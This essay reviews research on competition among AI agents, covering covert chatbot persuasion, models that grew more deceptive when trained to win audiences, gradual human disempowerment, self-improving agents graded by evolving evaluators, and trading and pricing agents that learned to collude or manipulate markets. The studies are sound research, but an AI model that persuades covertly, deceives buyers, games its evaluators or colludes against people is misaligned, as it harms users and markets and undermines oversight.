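### Waiting for the subject to come up

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change users' political views without their noticing. They built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's assistant covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, for eight weeks whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive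 conversation.

The open conversation raised support for a specific basic-income proposal by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from no change, though a more sensitive three-question measure detected a small effect. Most of the difficulty was finding a chance to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics for conversation, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

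This difficulty comes from people's limited interest in politics, not from rivals or a shortage of compute, and a longer or cleverer argument doesn't make people more interested. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. Their result is less reassuring about campaigns and fundraisers, who contact people to persuade them and don't have to wait for the subject to come up.

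### Winning an audience by deceiving it

Sellers also approach people openly and compete for the same buyers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what language models learn when training rewards them for winning such a competition. Two small open models, Llama and Qwen, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 readers, who chose between pairs of messages on the same subject. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most readers preferred and, in the version shown here, also on the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation.

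| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 56% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Llama | 55% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 58% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

These models had instructions to stay truthful. Yet one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, while the source article gave the toll as at least 78.

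The pattern has exceptions. Llama's social media posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. When El and Zou simulated a second audience, described by traits such as age and income instead of life stories, election disinformation didn't rise on average, but misrepresentation in sales rose with both audiences. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the models had learned something that works outside the simulation.

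If only one seller trains its model, the other loses customers. If both train, each wins half the sales, as before, and the extra false claims harm buyers, much as ordinary investors pay for the speed race between trading firms. In this experiment the increase was small, about three misleading pitches per thousand. But neither seller can reduce it by training harder, and a seller that went back to the untrained model would lose sales.

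### Why a balance among AI systems may not protect people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from markets to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and decide what to buy. It suggests that another reason may matter more, which is that economies and governments can't run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials can't neglect them all. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them.

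AI could remove this need even if no AI system tries to seize power. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that let faster, cheaper AI systems decide, and governments would feel similar pressure from other governments. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

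Ten AI-run firms could stay evenly matched for decades, and each would still have a reason to replace its staff. Close competition might even strengthen that reason, since a firm that paused to consult people would quickly fall behind.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets, governments and the public all influence one another. Governments can restrain markets, and voters and public opinion can restrain governments, but companies can also use their money to shape both laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did. Fixing one institution can also put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI firms and supports everyone who has lost their job, its citizens depend on it, but it no longer needs their taxes.

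Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that cooperation among AI systems might not protect people any better than rivalry. Animals often help others that can return the favour. AI systems could do the same among themselves, but people would eventually have little to offer them in return. People seldom cooperate with ravens for much the same reason. Groups that cooperate can also outcompete groups that don't, but a group of AI systems that included people would lose to one that left them out, unless the people contributed something.

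Hendrycks's argument is strongest for AI systems that pursue interests of their own. An agent that reliably serves its owner will cooperate with whomever the owner chooses, though that could still leave out everyone who doesn't own one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that regulation will lag behind AI but don't measure by how much. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If the resulting upheaval slowed AI development, institutions would have more time to respond.

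### Help from AI, from rivals and from rules

The fund manager could use an AI agent too, so A would then face another improving rival instead of an unaided person. How much this helps the manager depends on the agent. People with weaker agents may do worse without noticing, as in Anthropic's market for employees' belongings. *The Automated but Risky Game* found that an agent's errors can also cause losses for its user.

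Using AI also doesn't necessarily make people more capable. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) finds that talking to a chatbot can correct false beliefs but builds no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. If everyone relies on the same few models, the developers of those models gain influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a debate use the same model, its developer could tilt the debate by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

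Rivals might protect the manager by exposing each other. If A overprices a bond, B can point this out and offer a cheaper one. El and Zou, whose simulated readers saw no rebuttals, suggest that real users, who can look things up, might punish fabrication and so discourage it. However, B has little reason to expose a practice that it also profits from. Exposure also helps only if the manager can tell whose claims are accurate.

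Some rules can work even if the regulator's abilities barely improve. A limit on the length and speed of AI messages would have removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters, and a regulator could check compliance without understanding the arguments. Similarly, an exchange that holds an auction every second doesn't need to be faster than its traders. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure, a less restrictive rule, in an experiment with 1,500 participants. Telling them that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by a quarter of a standard deviation, while telling them only that it was an AI made almost no difference.

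Developers can also impose rules. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They met no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media, and nobody could stop them from training open models such as Llama and Qwen. A rule about the messages themselves would also cover messages from open models, but a campaign that evaded it would gain an advantage over those that complied, so someone would still have to detect violations.

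### Tests that evolve with the agents they grade

A regulator could also test agents before allowing them to trade. If the test stays the same, agents will eventually score so well that it no longer separates good ones from bad ones, or they will learn to pass it without becoming safer. Developers have the same problem when they let an agent improve itself by editing its own code and keeping the changes that raise its score. The computer scientist Alex Iacob explains in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that the test then limits how good the agent can get.

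Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to raise the ceiling by letting the evaluator evolve too. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Practical versions try changes out instead of proving anything. In this one, a language model edits a growing collection of programs, each containing agents that do a task and evaluators that grade the work. The search runs in periods called epochs:

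1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent, so all the scores are comparable.
2. The search meanwhile develops challengers and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers with recorded decisions to accept or reject. Iacob and colleagues call this set the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the frozen evaluator if it does better on the anchor.
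4. The search then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, and regrades old agents only when it returns to them.

The comparison in step 3 allows for luck. The score for an evaluator with *S* right answers and *F* wrong ones is the fifth percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, a cautious estimate of its true accuracy. Nine right out of ten gives 64%, while 85 out of 100 gives 78%, so the evaluator with the longer record ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy.

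In programming, the evolving evaluator and the ordinary tests both checked the code. The resulting agent solved 23 of 28 unseen tasks (82.1%) on the DeepSWE benchmark, only two more than a search with fixed evaluation (75.0%).

Paper writing has no ordinary tests, and the gain there was larger. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 21.8% of the papers from the fixed-evaluator search and 38.8% from the evolving one, with a similar amount of search. With about five times as much search, the figure reached 40.5%. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system, but the other three also accepted more papers. No human expert judged the papers, so the writers may just have become better at pleasing automated reviewers.

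In a smaller experiment, the reviewer never changed. The writer improved until the reviewer accepted all 75 of the papers used to check progress, whereas only half of the human-written papers in the data had been good enough to accept. Once the reviewer accepted all 75, its verdicts could no longer guide the search.

Evaluators can also share the preferences of the agents they grade. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded a replaced reviewer's successors for rejecting the AI-written papers it had accepted. The new reviewer accepted about 30% of papers from either source, but it agreed with the known decisions on only 80% of human-written papers, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. The reward is also justified only if the AI-written papers deserved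 rejection, which nobody checked.

Making the task harder on a schedule can also keep a test challenging. In one experiment, Iacob and colleagues had agents design rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and gradually added obstacles. They then asked the best agent from each search to design rewards for jumping, which none of the agents had practised. All five searches with obstacles led to a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them.

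The anchor stays fixed. If the search scores every candidate on the whole anchor, each new evaluator must get at least one more example right than the last, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted papers allows at most 100 replacements. An evaluator that got every paper right could not score any higher. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that even a good anchor limits evaluators to the judgements it contains, and that a weak or biased one lets them drift. Rewarding reviewers for rejecting earlier AI-written papers keeps the target changing, but a higher score then no longer means a better evaluator by any constant standard.

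The anchor can include automated tests for programming, but someone has to decide which papers are good. As the writers improve, new examples will require harder judgements, and experts' time doesn't get cheaper with compute. A regulator that wanted its test to keep up with trading agents would likewise need more and more cases in which people can still recognise misconduct.

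## Whether rivalry produces maximizers or satisficers

Premise 5 of the Red Queen argument is that an agent with a fixed relative bound stays as far from maximizing as before. But the bound limits only what the agent can do, and rivalry may also change how much of that capacity it uses. If agent A stops at a good enough option while its rival B keeps searching, B gets more of the contested trades, and A's owner may retrain A, replace it or go out of business. If this happens often enough, the only agents left could be those that search for as long as searching is profitable. Economists have debated the same claim about firms since 1950.

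### Survival of the maximizers

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that a firm that can't foresee results can't pick the most profitable plan, because each plan has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. The plan with the highest average profit may also carry the largest risk of ruin. Alchian therefore asked which firms survive, whatever they intend. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations, the only people still driving before long will be on that road. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict the traffic without assuming that any traveller planned a route.

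In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that firms prosper when they happen to act as a maximizer would and shrink when they don't, as Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection*. On this view, economists can treat the surviving firms as if they maximized, even if habit or chance guides them. Stephen Enke had made a more careful version of the claim two years earlier, limiting it to the long run and to industries with active competition, where a firm has to earn nearly the most it can just to stay in business.

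Alchian claimed only that a firm survives if it makes a profit, which it can do by being better than its actual competitors. In a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". This is a weaker claim than saying that rivalry produces maximizers or that it produces satisficers.

Suppose a trading agent costs $1,000 a day to run and the best possible agent would bring in $1,500. If agent A brings in $1,100 and agent B brings in $1,200, both survive. They fall short of the best possible agent by $400 and $300, and this gap is called slack. The slack disappears only if a competitor gets close to $1,500 and takes enough trades from A and B to push them below $1,000. If every agent on the exchange is a satisficer, there is no maximizer for the market to select.

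Long survival doesn't prove much either, because it can result from luck alone. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

### Why selection may miss

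Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that a market rewards firms' actions, not the rules behind them, an argument Tokumaru sets out in *Innovation and Organization*. Suppose agent A always looks for the most underpriced bond, while agent B buys any bond underpriced by at least ten cents. As long as no bond is underpriced by more than ten cents, both make the same purchases and the same profit, so the market can't remove B. A bigger bargain would reveal the difference, but B fails only if bigger bargains keep appearing for long enough. An agent's good record in one market is therefore weak evidence of how hard it will search in another.

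Winter also pointed out that new firms with poor rules may enter faster than the market removes old ones. And when a successful firm expands, it changes the prices it pays and receives, so the rule that made it successful may no longer be the best.

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. A maximizer drives out a firm that doesn't maximize if their owners are equally patient and the maximizer's return is consistently higher. But as firms grow, prices move and change which firms are most profitable. In some of the paper's examples, the market never settles, and its output stays inefficient even though every surviving firm maximizes.

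Patience matters because survival in the model depends on a firm's gross return multiplied by its owner's discount factor, the value to the owner today of a dollar next year. A maximizer that earns 10% for an owner with a discount factor of 0.90 scores 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99. A firm that earns 8% for an owner with a factor of 0.95 scores 1.08 × 0.95, or about 1.03. If those figures persist, the less profitable firm reinvests more and eventually crowds out the maximizer.

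Maximizing expected profit can bankrupt a firm when profits are uncertain. Blume and Easley's survey describes a proof by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that a firm which maximizes the expected value of its owners' dividends never lets its reserves grow beyond some limit. A long enough run of losses then bankrupts it. Suppose the reserve covers two bad years, one good year refills it, and each year has a one in five chance of being bad. The firm will go bankrupt after 155 years on average, when it first has three bad years in a row. A firm that kept more cash would pay its owners less and last longer. In simulations by Ulrich Witt that Tokumaru cites, maximizers earned the most but survived less often than firms that followed simple adaptive rules. The maximizers had built almost exactly the capacity they expected to need, so they had no margin when demand changed unexpectedly.

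Size can also protect slack. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) summarises work by the sociologist William Barnett in which large organizations survived through institutional advantages despite being weak competitors. Small organizations had no such protection, so those that survived were usually strong.

Some of these objections are weaker for AI agents than for firms. An owner can replace an agent in an afternoon, and most frontier models on OpenRouter lose most of their market share within months, so selection among agents can be much faster than among banks or factories. But the conditions agents compete under also change faster. Alchian argued that trial and error can't lead a firm to the best action in a changing environment, because the firm learns only whether its own result was tolerable, not what a different action would have earned under the same conditions.

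### Winning the comparison at a loss

Competition among a few firms can select for something other than maximum profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power may outlast a maximizer by giving up some of its own profit, as long as its rival loses more. He called this behaviour spiteful.

For example, in a market with two firms, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone, so both are maximizing. Now one firm raises its output to 6.

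| Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

Firm 1's profit falls from 16 to 12, but firm 2's falls to 8. If investors back whichever firm did better, or a bad year bankrupts the poorer one, firm 1 is better off despite its lower profit.

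If firm 2 keeps maximizing its own profit, its best reply is to cut its output to 3. It then earns 9 while firm 1 earns 18, which is more than firm 1 earned before it attacked. If firm 2 copies the winner instead, both produce 6 units, the price drops to zero and neither earns anything. Two firms that cared only about beating each other would keep producing 6 units each, because a firm that produced any other amount against a rival's 6 would earn less than its rival.

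The result depends on market power. A firm with a thousandth of the market can't move the price enough to hurt anyone, so it comes out ahead by earning as much as possible. The trading agents would be in Schaffer's situation if they were the only two large traders in an obscure bond, or if the owner of an exchange gave a monthly bonus to whichever made more money. A might then use some of its looks to spoil B's trades.

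Firm 1 is maximizing its lead instead of its profit, rather than satisficing, because making 6 units gives it the largest lead it can get over a rival that makes 4. An agent rewarded for winning can also score lower than it could on an absolute scale. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's leading players in 2016 and 2017, learned to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin. When ahead, it would give up points to make victory slightly safer, so an observer who counted points would have taken it for a satisficer.

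### When good enough means as good as the others

A satisficer's behaviour depends on what sets its aspiration level. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon said that aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. If B takes all the bargains on the exchange, A's results get worse and its aspiration level drops, so it settles for less. Premise 5, that an agent responds to stronger rivals by lowering its standards, relies on something like this.

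But A's owner may judge A by B's results. In the earlier search example, where options are worth between 0 and 1, suppose the two agents take turns, each accepting the first option that beats the other's latest find. If every find is average for its turn, A starts with an option worth 0.50. B then needs an average of two looks to beat 0.50, and finds 0.75. A needs four to beat 0.75, and finds 0.875. Each search halves the remaining distance to 1 and takes twice as many looks as the one before, so the eleventh takes an average of 1,024 looks to improve on 0.999.

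The two agents together approach the best option, although neither tries to find it. They also spend too much on searching. When each look costs 0.02, searching is worth its cost only until an agent has an option worth 0.80. The fourth search costs 0.16 on average and finds an option worth only 0.06 more than the one it had to beat. Halving the price of a look lets each agent afford searches twice as long, which adds only one search to the series. The agents' relative bounds stay the same, but both end up nearer to the best option, so premise 5 fails even when the other four hold.

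In a 1996 study, William Barnett and Morten Hansen described this kind of race among Illinois banks over most of the twentieth century. A bank that is losing customers looks for improvements until its results are acceptable again. Its rivals then lose customers and start looking too. Each bank satisfices, but competition keeps restarting its search. Banks that had recently faced competition were less likely to fail. Competition in the distant past didn't help and could do harm, because banks had learned to deal with conditions that no longer existed. According to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, Barnett's later work also found that competition improved performance until conditions changed and the old lessons began to hurt it.

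The outcome reverses if firms compare themselves with firms in other markets. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy of many markets with two firms each. A firm must earn at least the economy's average profit to survive in the long run, so that average becomes its aspiration level. A firm that falls short tries something different.

Suppose every market in this economy is the one in the table. In half of them both firms make 4 units and earn 16, and in the other half both make 3 and earn 18, so the average profit is 17. The firms earning 18 are satisfied and change nothing, while those earning 16 keep experimenting until both make 3. As they do, the average rises, and any firm still earning less than 18 becomes dissatisfied. A firm could also earn 18 by making 6 units against a rival's 3, but the rival would earn only 9 and would keep experimenting. Eventually, therefore,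 every pair restricts output as a cartel would. The firms reach this point without an agreement and without maximizing their own profits, since each could earn more by producing more.

Memory has a similar effect. Bergin and Bernhardt showed that players who imitate whatever has done best on average over a long history end up cooperating. In the duopoly, producing 6 units looks good on the day it earns 12 against the rival's 8, but its average payoff drops sharply once both firms have produced 6 and earned nothing.

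People can take a long time to start colluding. Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues had volunteers play a market game for 1,200 periods, far longer than usual. The players competed fiercely for the first 50, as in earlier experiments. Then output began to fall, and pairs of players eventually came close to full collusion. A researcher who had stopped after 50 periods would have concluded that rivalry removes all the profit.

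### Trading algorithms that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* whether trading agents would also learn to stop competing. In their simulated market, several speculators know an asset's true value. The more they buy when it is underpriced, the faster its price rises and the less profit remains for any of them. As in the duopoly, all would earn more if each traded less.

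The speculators are Q-learning programs, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated value, *Q*, for every action in every situation. After each round it updates the entry for the action it took:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best *Q* in the next situation).

Here *ρ* is the weight on future profit, and *α*, the forgetting rate, is the weight on the latest experience. The program often tries random actions at first, then does so less and less as training goes on.

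Goldstein (2026) reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the programs learned to hold back without communicating or being told to do so. They did this when other people's random trading was light or heavy, but not when it was moderate.

When random trading is light, the programs learn to punish cheating. If the price moves further than restrained trading would explain, they all trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profit. The threat of this punishment makes restraint more profitable for each program. Heavy random trading makes this impossible because the programs can't tell cheating from chance price movements. Dou and colleagues proved that even fully rational traders couldn't sustain such a scheme under those conditions.

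The programs nevertheless colluded in heavy noise, through a mistake in learning that Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Ignoring future profits, suppose aggressive trading earns 6 on average with wide swings, cautious trading always earns 5, and *α* is 0.1. A program that correctly values aggressive trading at 6 then loses 14 in a bad round. Its estimate falls to 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 14 = 4, so it switches to cautious trading. It updates only its estimates for actions it takes, so the incorrect estimate stays at 4. Good luck doesn't cause a lasting error, because a program that overvalues aggressive trading keeps using it and soon corrects the estimate. If every speculator makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more.

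A lower forgetting rate makes the estimates more accurate but requires more rounds of training, and therefore more compute. In one extension, Dou and colleagues let the programs choose how sophisticated their learning would be. The programs tended to all settle on less advanced learning, although any one of them could have earned more by upgrading alone. An upgrade would have made the others' strategies unprofitable and pushed them to upgrade too, until little profit remained for anyone. In the simulation, the race stopped with available compute unused, whereas high-frequency trading firms face the same temptation and keep buying speed.

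More capable programs don't necessarily compete harder. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a second paper by the same three economists, studies trading programs that can also anticipate how their actions will affect later rounds. It finds that these programs can coordinate to manipulate the market. They push a price up, draw in investors who buy whatever is rising, and then sell to them. These agents cooperate with their rivals but still search hard for profit at other people's expense.

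### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein plays down the usual worry that people behave differently in a laboratory than outside it, because AI agents "do not know the difference between the two". That is reasonable for a Q-learning table but less so for a language model, which can sometimes recognise a test. The simulated market may also differ from a real one, even if the agents behave the same in both.

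The simulations differ considerably from real markets. Every speculator in the main simulations uses the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. The programs receive only a few numbers about the market, and they can learn together over a very long run in which the market's rules never change. In a real market, a new kind of trader could arrive at any time. Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and note that real trading programs may not use Q-learning. Identical agents are more realistic than they sound, though, because many firms build on the same few models.

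Other trained traders come closer to the textbook ideal. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained agents with deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, and compared them with the best possible policy for a trader who knows exactly how the market works. The agents responded to signals and prices in the right direction, but in some conditions the size of their response fell short of the best policy.

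In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing algorithms trained with Q-learning could learn to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran a similar experiment in 2024 in which agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The agents soon charged well above the competitive price, although their instructions didn't mention collusion. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it also reminded the agent that undercutting a competitor brings more sales. So a language model may hold back or compete depending on a sentence or two from its owner, and its behavior under one set of instructions doesn't show what it would do under another.

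Field evidence is thinner. The best-known study, by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, found higher margins at German petrol stations where competing stations had adopted pricing algorithms, but they had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how prices moved. Goldstein says no available data show which traders use which algorithms in financial markets. Nobody yet knows how common algorithmic collusion is, or whether it happens at all on real exchanges. Regulators would also have trouble acting on it, because they usually look for evidence of communication or intent, and these programs can collude without either.

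### Which kinds of rivalry remove slack

Rivalry is most likely to remove slack where many competitors are too small to affect the price, newcomers can enter easily, and at least one competitor already performs close to the best possible level. These conditions also have to last long enough for the losers to fail. A market for routine analysis, in which hundreds of firms value the same bonds, comes close to meeting them. An agent there can't lower its aspiration level when rivals improve, because the lower level no longer covers its costs. If there are only two or three rivals, they may compete until none of them profits when they compare themselves with each other, but may stop competing when they compare themselves with the rest of the economy.

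Almost all of this comes from models of firms and may not fully apply to trained agents. A market can only remove a firm or let it grow, but training adjusts an agent directly towards whatever its developer rewards, so it can produce a maximizer before the agent has met a single competitor. The developer can also train an agent to stop at a fixed level or limit how long it searches. The agent won't lift that limit because a rival has done better, but its owner might. If A loses trades to B because A stops at 0.80, whoever chose that level will be under pressure to raise it, and cheaper compute makes raising it less expensive.
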